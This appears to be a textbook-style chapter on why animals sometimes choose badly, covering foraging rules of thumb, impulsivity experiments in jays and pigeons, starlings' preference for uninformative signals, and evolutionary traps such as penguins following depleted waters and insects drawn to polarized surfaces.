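Natural selection favours a decision rule, such as an ant's preference for sweet liquids, because of the results it has had in the native environment, regardless of how it would perform elsewhere. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) offers this as one explanation of why animals sometimes decide badly. Several rules may perform well where they evolved, but some of them may perform very badly in a new environment, such as a laboratory.

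Biologists call a simple rule that gives roughly the right behaviour a rule of thumb. Innes Cuthill and colleagues found evidence of one in starlings in 1990. The birds made short and long trips between patches of food, and how long they stayed in a patch depended on the length of the trip they had just made. Under the marginal value theorem, their stay should depend only on the average for the whole habitat.

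Suppose trips alternate between 5 and 25 seconds, and every patch yields √t units of food in t seconds, like the square-root patches used earlier. The best stay is then 15 seconds in every patch, which earns 0.129 units per second. An animal that stays as long as its last trip took earns 0.121, about 7 per cent less. But if trips are short all morning and long all afternoon, matching each stay to the last trip gives the best possible rate in both halves of the day, and a fixed stay of 15 seconds does not. So whether relying on the last trip is a mistake depends on how travel times vary where starlings live.

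### Impatient blue jays

Psychologists test an animal's patience by offering it a choice between a small reward that comes soon and a larger one that comes later. The animal, usually a pigeon or a rat, waits through a fixed interval between trials, chooses, then waits for the food and eats it. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, call a choice impulsive if the animal takes the small reward when the large one would give it more food in the long run. Animals commonly do this, and the length of the interval between trials has almost no effect on what they choose. This is odd because the interval resembles the travel time between food patches, which does affect how long animals stay in each one.

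In 2001 David Stephens and D. Anderson compared the two situations directly in captive blue jays. In the choice task, a jay could have two food pellets after a short delay or four after a longer one. The delay was 5 or 50 seconds for two pellets and 60 or 90 seconds for four, with 30, 60 or 90 seconds between trials, making twelve combinations (reported in Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024, *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*).

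Stephens and Anderson also tested each combination in a patch version. After the same interval, a single signal appeared, and the jay hopped forward to a perch and waited for two pellets. It could then stay for two more or leave and start a new interval. They set the delays so that leaving gave the same food in the same time as choosing the small reward, and staying matched choosing the large one.

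When the delay is 5 seconds for the small reward and 60 seconds for the large one, and the interval is 90 seconds, a jay that always takes the small reward gets 2 pellets every 95 seconds, or 76 an hour. A jay that always takes the large one gets 4 pellets every 150 seconds, or 96 an hour. These rates are the same in both tasks.

Suppose jays use a short-term rule of picking whichever option gives the most food per second between the choice and the next food. In the choice task, the small reward gives 2/5, or 0.4 pellets per second, and the large one gives 4/60, or 0.067. A jay using the rule therefore picks the small reward and loses a fifth of the food it could have had. In the patch, staying brings 2 pellets in 55 seconds, or 0.036 per second. Leaving brings 2 pellets only after a new interval and another 5-second wait, 95 seconds in total, or 0.021 per second. A jay using the same rule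 therefore stays, which is also the better choice in the long run.

The short-term rule always picks the better option in this kind of patch. If a jay always stays, its long-term rate is 4/150, the time-weighted average of 2/95 and 2/55. Staying therefore beats leaving exactly when 2/55 is greater than 2/95, which is the comparison the short-term rule makes. The same reasoning applies to a bird deciding whether to add a poorer type of prey to its diet. The table below shows what happens with the 5-second and 60-second delays as the interval changes.

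| Interval (seconds) | Pellets per hour, small or leave | Pellets per hour, large or stay | Rule's pick in the choice task | Rule's pick in the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 206 | 160 | Small (right) | Leave (right) |
| 60 | 111 | 120 | Small (wrong) | Stay (right) |
| 90 | 76 | 96 | Small (wrong) | Stay (right) |

The rule gives different answers in the two tasks because the interval falls in a different place. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (2015) explains that every delay in the patch task comes between a choice and some food. In the choice task, the interval comes after the food and before the next choice, so a rule that counts only the time from a choice to the food leaves it out.

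The jays behaved much as this account predicts. In the patch task, they roughly followed the long-term rate of reward in deciding whether to stay or leave, and their preference was strong when the difference in rates was large. In the choice task, they responded only weakly to the long-term rate and still took the small reward quite often when the large one gave a higher rate.

The short-term rule picks the wrong reward in only three of the twelve combinations, but it may also explain why the jays' preferences were weaker in the other nine. With delays of 50 and 60 seconds and a 30-second interval, the large reward is better by the short-term rule in both tasks. The two short-term rates are 0.067 and 0.04 in the choice task, and 0.2 and 0.025 in the patch task. A bird that judges these rates imprecisely would make far more mistakes in the choice task.

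Selection may have left animals with such a short-sighted rule because, as Stevens and Stephens argue, most natural choices resemble the patch. A foraging animal usually has a default activity, such as searching for food, and now and then meets something it can stop to exploit before going back to the default. Staying in a patch doesn't prevent the animal from leaving later. Choices in which taking one thing rules out another are probably rare.

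A short-sighted rule may even earn more food than a far-sighted one. Animals judge long durations less precisely than short ones, so 3 seconds and 5 seconds are easier to tell apart than 11 and 13. A far-sighted rule that adds the same 8-second interval to both options makes them harder to compare, so an animal using it will sometimes choose wrongly.

### Whether the jays used one rule

The algebra shows that one rule could produce both results, but later experiments have made it look less likely that the jays used a single rule.

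In *Choice and context* (2003), Stephens and McLinn tested the idea on blue jays again. One result favoured it, because the jays in a patch task responded to the total of the interval and the first delay, regardless of how it was split between the two. But another experiment in the study did not support the hypothesis that one rule governs both patch and choice tasks. According to Gomes-Ng and colleagues, the jays this time tended to prefer the small reward about as much in the original patch task as in the choice task. They were much more patient in a reversed patch, where the large reward came first and staying brought only the small one.

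Gomes-Ng and colleagues then ran all three tasks with six pigeons. The small reward was two servings of grain after 5, 30 or 55 seconds, the large one was four servings after 60 seconds, and the interval was 40 seconds. In the choice task the pigeons preferred the small reward. In the original patch task they preferred to stay for the large reward. So far, these results resemble those from the blue jays.

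In the reversed patch, however, the pigeons also preferred to stay, even though staying earned them the small reward. They did so even when both rewards took 60 seconds to arrive, although any rule based on amounts and delays would favour leaving for four servings over staying for two. Results from the original patch hint at the same preference for staying. With a 5-second delay, leaving gives 2 servings every 45 seconds and staying gives 4 every 100, so leaving is slightly better by the long-term rate and by the short-term rule, yet all but one of the pigeons mostly stayed.

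These pigeons seem to have had a bias towards staying that happened to look like patience in one version of the task. Gomes-Ng and colleagues suggest the bias arose because staying turned on a light that came before food, whereas leaving turned on one that never did. They also note that blue jays store food in many places and may be more willing to move on than pigeons.

Evidence from other species is mixed as well. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* found that people came closer to the best decisions in a foraging task than in a choice task, but Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite a later study that found no difference. *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* reports a test in which wild toutouwai, a New Zealand robin, chose between a nearby reward and a better one further away. Some birds remained impulsive throughout, even though the task imitated natural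 foraging, so the strangeness of laboratory tests may not explain all the impatience animals show in them.

The 2001 result is still evidence against the idea that jays generally maximize their long-term rate of food intake. That idea described their choices fairly well in the patch task but poorly in another task that offered the same food for the same time. The patch results alone would not have shown this failure.

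### Paying for useless news

Starlings will give up most of their food to learn early whether they are going to be fed. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave six starlings a choice between two keys. After pecking either key, the bird waited ten seconds and then got food or nothing. One key gave food 20 per cent of the time, and as soon as the bird chose it, a coloured light showed whether food was coming. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time, but its lights did not show whether food was coming. The birds could not use the early information to change the outcome.

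With 25 seconds between trials, the informative key yields about 21 rewards an hour and the uninformative key about 51. The starlings chose the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time. Thomas Zentall and collaborators had already found the same preference in pigeons, and *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025) reports it in humans and in a range of other mammals and birds.

When Vasconcelos and colleagues lowered the informative key's chance of food to 15 per cent and then to 10 per cent, the birds' preference for it didn't change, though at 10 per cent they were giving up four-fifths of the food available to them. At 5 per cent they still chose it about three-quarters of the time on average, with more variation between birds. They switched to the other key only when the informative one never gave food.

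The starlings understood what the lights meant. Given a direct choice between a light that meant certain food and one that meant a 50 per cent chance of food, they chose the certain one in more than 80 per cent of trials. They rarely chose the light that meant no food.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing the keys to two kinds of prey. A predator that sees its prey get away stops chasing and looks for something else, so in the wild, learning that food isn't coming saves time. If the birds' way of valuing options evolved where animals don't wait for food that isn't coming, the birds may never count such waiting against an option.

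Let p be a key's chance of food and t the ten-second wait, and suppose the bird also ignores the interval between trials, as animals in the patience experiments do. The uninformative key is then worth p/t, or 0.05 rewards per second when p is 0.5. With the informative key, the bird counts the wait only when food is coming, so it gets p rewards in pt seconds of counted time. The p cancels, leaving 1/t, or 0.1 rewards per second. The informative key therefore looks twice as good to the bird as the uninformative one, whatever the informative key's own chance of food. This matches the birds' indifference to that chance down to 10 per cent.

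The paper also says that these preferences would maximize food if the birds could act on the information, but that is true only if very little time passes between opportunities. If a bird could leave as soon as it saw the bad light, the informative key would yield an average of 0.2 rewards every s + 2 seconds, where s is the search time between opportunities, and the other key would yield 0.5 rewards every s + 10 seconds. The informative key is better only if s is less than about 3.3 seconds. With the experiment's 25-second search time, it would yield only about half as much food as the other key. The explanation therefore requires birds to ignore search time as well as time spent waiting after the bad light. The paper argues that they do, because what they learn about a signal depends on how much better it is than its surroundings, so time that all the options share does not affect the comparison.

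A second experiment tested the explanation more strictly. For one group of starlings, the informative key signalled the outcome only at the end of the ten-second wait. If the birds simply liked a definite signal before the outcome, they should have kept choosing this key, but they chose the 50 per cent key almost exclusively.

For another group, Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the light that meant food, so the birds could tell that food was coming only from the absence of the light that meant no food. At first these starlings preferred the 50 per cent key, which was the better choice. After a few sessions they had learned what the missing light meant, and they switched to the informative key and got less food. Experience made their choices worse, when it should usually improve them.

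### Options met one at a time

The biologist Alex Kacelnik and colleagues have proposed that animals do not really compare options when they choose between them. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2013) starts from the fact that a forager usually meets opportunities one at a time and can pursue or skip each one. In their Sequential Choice Model, the animal responds to each option after a delay, which is shorter the better the option is compared with what the surroundings usually offer. When two options appear together, the two response processes run independently, and the animal takes whichever option it responds to first.

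If this is right, a starling that pecks faster at a red key than at a green one when each appears alone should choose the red key when both appear. In the information experiment, the birds' average response times over the previous 64 single-key trials closely predicted their choices, even in the group that changed its preference partway through. *Choosing fast and simply* (Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik, 2020) also reports that choosing between two options took the birds no extra time, which is hard to explain if they compare the options on the spot.

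On this account, an experiment that offers two options side by side measures a side effect of a system for deciding whether to stop for a single option. The system can work well at that task and still choose poorly between simultaneous options, a choice the animal's ancestors seldom faced. The response times don't explain why starlings respond quickly to a key that rarely delivers food, though. Explaining that still requires an account of how they value the key, such as the one about abandoned chases.

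### Inconsistent choices that maximize fitness

In 2006 Kacelnik labelled three senses of rationality that are close to those Bhui and colleagues use. E-rationality, the economist's sense, means making consistent choices. PP-rationality, the sense that interests philosophers and psychologists, means reasoning soundly. B-rationality means behaving in ways that maximize fitness across the circumstances in which the organism evolved.

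The starlings that always chose the informative key were consistent, so their choices pass the consistency test of E-rationality, even though the birds lost more than half their food by making them. The choices may also be B-rational, if the process that produced them does well in the wild. The experiment provides little evidence about PP-rationality, because it doesn't show that the birds reasoned.

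An animal can also be B-rational without being E-rational. Two common tests of consistency are transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Transitivity means that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding a less attractive option C should not change the choice between A and B. Hummingbirds, honeybees and even slime moulds have each apparently failed a test of this sort. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows mathematically that an animal maximizing its rate of food gain can fail both.

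A third option can change which of two others an animal should choose. Suppose a bird has ten minutes left before dark. Food A gives 6 units and takes six minutes to eat, and food B gives 7 units and takes ten minutes. If these are the only foods, the bird should eat B. If there is also a food C, which gives 4 units and takes four minutes, the bird should eat A and then C instead, for 10 units in the same ten minutes. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives a similar example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Because houses take different lengths of time to renovate, a third house on the market can change which of the first two is worth buying.

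Danger can have the same effect. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a forager choosing between safe, poor foods and risky, rich ones. If a very risky, very rich food is available, a fairly well-fed animal can eat the safest food for now and turn to the rich one in an emergency. Without that fallback, it may have to eat a moderately risky food to keep its reserves up. The very risky food can therefore change which of the other foods the animal chooses.

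These arguments work only if the unchosen option stays available. In a typical laboratory test, the experimenter removes it, and the options on one trial don't predict those on the next. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that animals may respond as though the options will persist. If so, their inconsistent choices would maximize fitness in a world like their native environment but would be errors in the test.

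### Telling a misfiring rule from a hidden optimum

An animal that appears to choose badly may be making a real error by following a rule that works elsewhere. Or it may be responding to the test in the best way, and the experimenter has overlooked something that matters to the animal. Experimenters can find out which by identifying and controlling any overlooked factor.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that differences in hunger caused an apparent failure of E-rationality in starlings. Adding a decoy, which is an inferior option, changed the birds' preferences between the original options, as it does in people. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but a starling has to learn about them by repeatedly eating what they provide, so birds trained with different sets of options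 ended up with different energy reserves. The decoy effect appeared when the birds' reserves differed and disappeared when they didn't.

A proposed hidden benefit may also be too small to explain the behaviour. The usual defence of impatience is that delayed food may never arrive, because a rival may steal it or a predator may interrupt the meal. If interruptions happen at a constant rate, 2 pellets after 5 seconds are worth as much as 4 after 60 only if an animal has a 50% chance of losing the food in every 55 seconds it waits. Stevens and Stephens doubt that interruptions in nature are anywhere near frequent enough to explain the impatience seen in experiments. When experiments on birds and humans introduced interruptions, the subjects did not become more impatient.

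This defence also fails to explain why animals shift towards the larger reward when both delays grow by the same amount. A constant risk of interruption would not cause this shift, because the extra delay would reduce the value of both rewards by the same proportion. The short-term rule does predict it. Adding 60 seconds to each delay changes the comparison from 2/5 against 4/60 to 2/65 against 4/120, which puts the larger reward slightly ahead.

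The case for a real error is strongest when the experiment is designed to rule out any benefit. Nothing the starlings learned from the lights could get them more food, yet they kept giving up food for that information over thousands of trials. It seems unlikely that getting the information early helped them by relieving some stress that matters to fitness. A bird would have to value that relief more than four-fifths of its available food, and it would be odd for the relief to vanish when the information came ten seconds later, just before the outcome.

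Showing that a rule misfires because of the particular environment it evolved in is much harder. Fawcett and colleagues recommend starting with a puzzling bias and looking for the simplest feature of natural environments that would make the bias beneficial. They acknowledge that other explanations may fit equally well. Biologists face the same difficulty when they repair a failed foraging model, except that here the modeller can adjust an ancestral environment that nobody can measure directly.

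Their remedy is to predict where a bias should be strong or weak. Honeybees used to a 50 per cent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a 20 per cent solution than bees that have only ever had the weaker one. This response can make sense where conditions fluctuate, because past conditions help predict future ones. Experimenters have found similar effects in starlings and various mammals but not in goldfish, toads or pigeons. If fluctuation explains the bias, it should be stronger in animals that feed on short-lived clumps of fruit or nectar than in grazers.

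Researchers have already made such a comparison for patience. In the wild, bonobos eat more of the abundant leafy plants around them, while chimpanzees depend more on scarcer fruit. An animal in a rich habitat has less reason to wait for the rest of any one meal, and bonobos were less patient than chimpanzees in captive tests. This is only weak support, because the two species differ in many ways besides their food supply. Fawcett and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which fruit flies or nematode worms would evolve for many generations under different patterns of environmental change and researchers would then check whether the predicted biases appear.

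## Evolutionary traps, where once reliable cues mislead

It is hard to prove why starlings' way of valuing food fails in a laboratory, because nobody can go back to the environment in which they acquired it. Some failures in the wild are easier to explain, because people changed the environment recently and biologists know what it was like before. Sea turtle hatchlings, for example, leave their nests at night and find the ocean by the light of the open horizon. Lights on beachfront buildings now lead some of them inland, where they are unlikely to survive.

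Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) described the general pattern in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*. An animal relies on a cue to make a decision, people suddenly alter the environment, and the cue no longer predicts a good outcome. They called this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the decision is about where to live. Evolutionary traps also include bad decisions about what to eat, whom to mate with and when to breed.

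Animals depend on cues because they usually have to decide before they can observe the outcome. A bird choosing a nest site in spring can't count the insects that will be there when its chicks hatch, so it may go by how green the leaves are. If foresters then spray the wood with insecticide, the leaves stay green but the chicks go hungry. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) uses a case like this to illustrate one of three ways a trap can arise, in which the habitat gets worse but the cue stays the same. A habitat can also become more attractive without getting any better, or become more attractive while getting worse, as it would if the spray gave the leaves a glisten that attracted birds.

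Robertson and Hutto call a trap severe if animals prefer the worse habitat, and an equal-preference trap if they can't tell it from a better one. To prove that either exists, they require evidence that animals prefer one habitat or like both equally, and that some reasonable measure of fitness differs between the two. For a severe trap, fitness must be lower in the preferred habitat. Preference is the hardest to show. Many researchers had inferred it from the number of nests in a habitat, but a habitat can be crowded because dominant birds have pushed weaker ones into it. It is better to offer animals a choice, or to see which habitat migrating birds fill first when they return.

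### What a rule does when its cue fails

Suppose an animal that follows a cue and approaches something gains 10 units of fitness if the cue is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Ignoring the cue leaves its fitness unchanged. If the cue is right with probability p, approaching changes fitness by an average of 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1. Approaching is therefore better than ignoring the cue whenever the cue is right more than 1 time in 11.

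| How often the cue is right | Average result of approaching | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +9.45 | Approach |
| 50% | +4.50 | Approach |
| 10% | +0.10 | Approach |
| 5% | −0.45 | Ignore |

One animal might always approach, while another tracks the cue's reliability and approaches only if it exceeds 1 in 11. If the cue has been right 95 per cent of the time for as long as the species has existed, the two behave identically. Tracking probably takes some time or energy, so selection should slightly favour the animal that always approaches. When reliability falls to 5 per cent, the animal that tracks it stops approaching, while the other continues and loses an average of 0.45 units each time.

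An optimizer model that assumes the animal has complete information predicts that it will stop responding to the misleading cue, while one that assumes the animal knows only what the cue used to mean predicts that it will continue. Both models have the same currency, and both would have fitted the animal's behaviour perfectly before the change.

The loss is larger if the animal also gives up a good habitat. Suppose a cue is still right 95 per cent of the time in an unaltered habitat, but only 5 per cent of the time in an altered one. An animal that prefers the altered habitat does worse by 9.9 units per choice than an animal that always picks the unaltered habitat. An animal that can't tell them apart chooses wrongly half the time, so it does worse by 4.95 units on average. This is why Robertson and Hutto expect severe traps to harm populations more.

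### Better than the real thing

In 1983 Gwynne and Rentz described male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles. According to *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019), the males recognize females by their size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture, and the short brown bottles had small bumps around the base. Males mobbed the bottles and ignored fertile females nearby. After the manufacturer removed the bumps, the males went back to the females. This was not a designed experiment, but the result is consistent with the bumps being one of the cues.

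A model in which the males maximize matings could still describe their behavior, but only if it put bottles and females in the same category. The categories that matter are the ones the animal uses, as with types of prey in foraging models.

The evidence is more systematic for insects that breed in water. Light reflected from water is partly polarized, which means that its waves vibrate more horizontally than in other directions. Many aquatic insects use this light to find water. Natural water bodies polarize about 30 to 80 per cent of the light they reflect, while asphalt, glass buildings, cars and solar panels commonly reach 95 per cent or more.

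Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, tested how aquatic flies respond to polarized light. They filled trays of five shades, from white to black, with salad oil and set them out at sunset beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. The white trays polarized light less than natural water does, at 16 per cent, while two shades were close to natural water, at 28 and 51 per cent, and two exceeded it, at 87 and about 99 per cent. The trays stood in rows 5, 10 and 50 metres from the river, and the researchers moved them every 20 minutes so that location would not favour any shade.

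The trays caught 6,720 flies. All seven families common enough to analyse were more numerous in the more polarized trays, especially those beyond the natural range. However, the darkest trays caught fewer biting midges and long-legged flies than the second-darkest. Black flies discriminated more strongly between shades when the trays were close to the river, while two other families showed a stronger preference at 50 metres from it than at 5.

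The trays measured only attraction, but other studies that Robertson and Hutto reviewed show the harm it can cause. Mayflies prefer some asphalt roads to the surface of a stream, and all the eggs they lay on the asphalt die. Dragonflies prefer pools of waste oil even when suitable water is nearby, and the oil kills them.

A fly that heads for the most polarized natural surface will end up at water. Selection could not have corrected the flies' response to surfaces with more than 80 per cent polarization, because almost none existed until recently.

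### Penguins in empty water

Young African penguins must find their own food soon after leaving the colony. In *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues (2017) fitted satellite transmitters to 54 of them from eight colonies, which together hold about 87 per cent of the species. The birds swam west or north to water of about 14.5 to 17.5 °C that was rich in chlorophyll, a sign of the microscopic plants on which the food chain depends. They averaged 57 centimetres per second in currents that averaged 15, so they weren't simply drifting.

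These waters once held many sardines and anchovies. Off Namibia, overfishing has left low-energy gobies and jellyfish in their place. Off South Africa, fishing and changes in the water's temperature and salinity have shifted the spawning fish eastward. The microscopic plants are still there, so the water still looks or smells right to a penguin. Sherley and colleagues suspect that the birds follow dimethyl sulfide, a gas given off where tiny animals graze on plankton, but they did not test this. Only the penguins from the Eastern Cape ended up where energy-rich fish were plentiful.

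In the Western Cape, about 19 per cent of young penguins survived their first year after 2001, compared with about 50 per cent before. Sherley and colleagues modelled the population with each rate. The model predicted 2,531 breeding pairs in 2015 with the lower rate and 5,026 with the higher one.

The trap can't explain the whole decline, because the modelled population shrank by 16 per cent a year even without it, compared with 21 per cent with it. The comparison also assumes that the trap caused the entire fall in juvenile survival, which tracking the birds can't show. The researchers inferred the penguins' preference from where they went, not from a choice experiment, although they strengthened the inference by following individual birds swimming actively towards these places.

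Adult penguins feed elsewhere, in waters that still have fish. They may have learned where to go, or the birds that survive to adulthood may be the ones that never went to the wrong place.

### When the animal changes

Natural selection can rescue a population from a trap by changing its preferences, but it can also lead a population into one. Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a meadow in Carson City, Nevada, used to lay their eggs on a small native plant, *Collinsia*. Cattle ranching brought in a European plantain, and the butterflies did very well on it despite having no history of adapting to it. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, attribute this to escape from a trade-off on the native plant, where females that laid more eggs lost more of their offspring. Over the following decades, the population evolved to depend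 completely on the plantain.

After ranching ended in 2005, tall grasses grew over the plantain and shaded the heat-loving caterpillars, as Cosmos reported in *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm*. Searches between 2008 and 2012 found no checkerspots, although the native plant was still there. In 2013 and 2014, butterflies that fed only on the native plant recolonized the meadow.

The preference for plantain benefited the butterflies as long as the cattle stayed. A biologist who measured it during those years would have correctly found the butterflies close to optimal. UT Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction* reports that Singer and Parmesan nevertheless predicted the extinction in 1993. To do so, they had to consider both how well the butterflies did on plantain and what kept it available.

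Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, saw a trap form in the laboratory while the plants stayed the same. They bred two-spotted spider mites, a common greenhouse pest, on tomato for ten generations. In each generation, 100 females from each population had a day to choose between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. In four populations, only the mites that chose tomato could breed, and in another four, only those that chose cucumber could. In the last four, the choice that allowed mites to breed alternated between the two plants.

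This is about as strong as selection on a choice can be, but the mites' preference did not evolve. In all three treatments they continued to favour cucumber, even though they had become better suited to tomato relative to cucumber. At the start they reproduced about equally well on both plants, and by the end they did better on tomato.

Mortier and Bonte think the populations may have had too little genetic variation in preference for selection to act on. They also found signs that performance changed partly by chance, since the mites seem to have lost ability on cucumber rather than gained it on tomato. But limited variation and chance changes are also possible in small wild populations.

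Animals may escape a trap more easily when their preference comes from experience. Mites that grew up on cucumber chose it more often than mites that grew up on tomato did. If some animals end up in the better habitat by accident, their offspring will tend to prefer it, and the trap should gradually disappear.

### What predicts who falls in

In *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019), Greggor and colleagues ask why some animals cope with a new situation and others don't. Much depends on how closely the new cue resembles an old one. Australian bush rats, for instance, react more strongly to unfamiliar predators that are closely related to ones they know. The resemblance helps the rats because both kinds of predator are dangerous. Many seabirds eat floating plastic, which gives off dimethyl sulfide, the gas that may attract the penguins. Here the resemblance is harmful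 because eating plastic and eating food have different consequences. So we can't predict whether an animal will do well just from knowing that it will treat a new object like a familiar one.

The harm done by past mistakes matters too. In the earlier calculation, where a correct approach gained 10 and a mistake lost 1, approaching was worthwhile if the cue was right more than 9 per cent of the time. If a mistake had lost 100, the cue would have had to be right more than 91 per cent of the time. When a new object looks like things that were food half the time in the species' past, animals should try it if past mistakes did little harm and leave it alone if they were deadly.

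Cautious animals avoid poisoned bait, but they also ignore harmless new foods. Greggor and colleagues count this excess caution as a trap too, and predict it for species that live among many poisonous prey. Animals sometimes avoid good restored habitats, and yellow-eyed penguins waste energy on stress responses to passing tourists.

Even full knowledge of past harms and benefits may not be enough, because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, show this with the hawk-dove game, a standard model of animals competing for a resource, in which a "hawk" fights for the resource and a "dove" doesn't. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole resource, two doves get half each on average, and two hawks fight, which harms the loser. If the resource is worth 1 and losing a fight is worth −2, the population is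 stable when hawk is played half the time, and every animal averages 0.25 per encounter.

That balance could exist because half the animals are born hawks, every animal plays hawk at random half the time, or every animal adjusts its aggression to the value of the resource. An observer who recorded only how often fights occurred overall could not tell these populations apart. The figures below show the average payoff just after the resource changes in value.

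| How the population keeps its balance | Resource worth 1 | Falls to 0.5 | Rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are born hawks | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each plays hawk at random half the time | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each adjusts to the resource's value | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

When the resource loses value, the animals that adjust do best because they fight less. When it gains value, they do worst because three-quarters of them now play hawk and injure each other. The first two populations have the same average payoffs but should evolve differently. When the resource's value falls to 0.5, born hawks in the first population lose 0.125 per encounter and born doves gain 0.125, so the doves should spread. In the second population, everyone gets the same payoff.

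### Learning as an escape

Nearly all animals can learn, but an animal learns to stop approaching something harmful only if it survives the mistake, notices the outcome and connects the two. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road cannot try again, and a frog that leaves after spawning never finds out that the pond dried up.

Predators that eat Australia's toxic cane toads show how much the first encounter matters. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (Greggor, Clayton and colleagues, 2014) reports that small marsupials called planigales learn to avoid the toads after eating a little of the poison, while northern quolls, which are larger marsupials, attack big toads and die. Quolls can also learn to avoid toads. Researchers fed some of them small dead toads laced with a chemical that causes nausea, and these quolls avoided live toads after release.

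An animal that survives its mistakes may still have good reason to ignore them, because a run of failures is weak evidence of change if the cue often failed before. If a cue has been right 95 per cent of the time, two failures in a row would happen by chance only once in 400 times, so they suggest that something has changed. A cue that was right only 20 per cent of the time was still worth following in the earlier calculation, but it would fail ten times in a row by chance about 11 per cent of the time. Greggor and colleagues therefore expect animals used to variable rewards to keep approaching an option that has gone bad.

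Learning can also rely on an assumption that no longer holds. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, followed red-necked grebes, a diving waterbird, on fish ponds in eastern Poland. Some ponds held newly hatched carp, which were too small to eat in spring but were good food by the time the grebes had chicks. Others held year-old carp, with enough small fish to attract adult grebes in spring, but these fish soon grew too big for chicks to swallow and reduced the supply of insects and amphibians.

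The grebes did learn from their experience. Pairs from bad ponds moved the next year in 33 of 40 cases, while pairs from good ponds moved in only 12 of 53. Of the 33 that left bad ponds, 25 went to ponds that had been good the year before, and many seem to have inspected their new pond in advance. But the farmers moved the fish around, so between 20 and 100 per cent of ponds changed type, depending on the place and year.

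If good and bad ponds are equally common and equally likely to change from one type to the other, a grebe that moves to one of last year's good ponds finds it still good 80 per cent of the time when a fifth of the ponds change, and never when all of them do. This rule beats choosing at random only if fewer than half the ponds change. The grebes had avoided being misled by the supply of fish in spring, but they did so by relying on last year's conditions, which can also mislead them.

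Learning can even create a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to get but poor food for their chicks. The adult gets a meal on each trip, so nothing prompts it to stop following the boats.

### How common traps are

Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or that other researchers had cited as showing one. Only eight included a reasonable measure of preference, and only five met all three criteria. Two of those five had no replication. Many of the others were not designed to test for a trap, so they weren't necessarily bad studies, but biologists had been much too quick to cite them as examples.

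Robertson and Blumstein have since identified 43 papers that clearly demonstrated traps, in 100 species. Their search collected 594 papers, including every one that used the search terms or was linked by citation to three major reviews, so the other 551 were not necessarily mistaken reports of traps. About half of the 100 species are endangered. Traps may have helped to endanger them, or biologists may study rare animals more closely.

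None of these figures measures how often animals fail when they meet something new. Measuring that would require a representative sample of new situations, including the ones that animals handle well, and nobody has collected one. Biologists are probably more likely to publish when they see beetles mating with a beer bottle than when they see beetles ignore one, which should make failures look more common than they are.

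Other biases work in the opposite direction, causing researchers to miss traps. Measuring both preference and fitness takes a lot of data, and people may not be able to perceive the cue at all. For example, studies of adult penguins missed the trap that was killing young penguins.

Many animals do cope with changed environments. Prey often flee from an introduced predator the first time they see it, and some primates have learned to disable snares. Even a measured preference for an unusual site may be harmless. One study that Robertson and Hutto reviewed found that goldeneye ducks preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge, but it detected no disadvantage to nesting there. The field cases therefore show that a well-adapted animal can fail badly in a changed environment, but not that it usually will.

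### What one can still predict

A model in which mayflies maximize their surviving offspring predicts that they will fly to water, choose a surface that reflects strongly polarized light, and lay eggs that hatch. When they lay their eggs on a road, only the prediction about the surface is correct. The young penguins also did what their ancestors did, swimming quickly and directly to cold, productive water. In both cases, the animals' behavior could still be predicted from the cue they followed, but no longer from the benefit that the cue used to bring.

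Predictions based on the cues animals follow are reliable enough to be useful. Solar panels attract egg-laying insects because the panels polarize light, so adding a grid of unpolarized white lines should make the panels less attractive. Robertson and Blumstein report that the grid eliminated the attraction. Pest controllers deliberately set evolutionary traps, and Robertson and colleagues (2017) found that these traps work and are highly specific to the target species. If we modeled insects as optimizers that know where their eggs will hatch, we would have no reason to expect either result.

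The optimizer model can still suggest which rule is likely to have evolved. Trimmer and colleagues describe a modeller working out the best way to respond to a cue under the old conditions, then assuming that the animal still responds that way under the new ones. This requires knowing what the cue is and how the animal responds to it, and the hawk-dove populations show that this can't be inferred from successful behaviour. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, judged that biologists still poorly understood the senses and mental processes behind traps.

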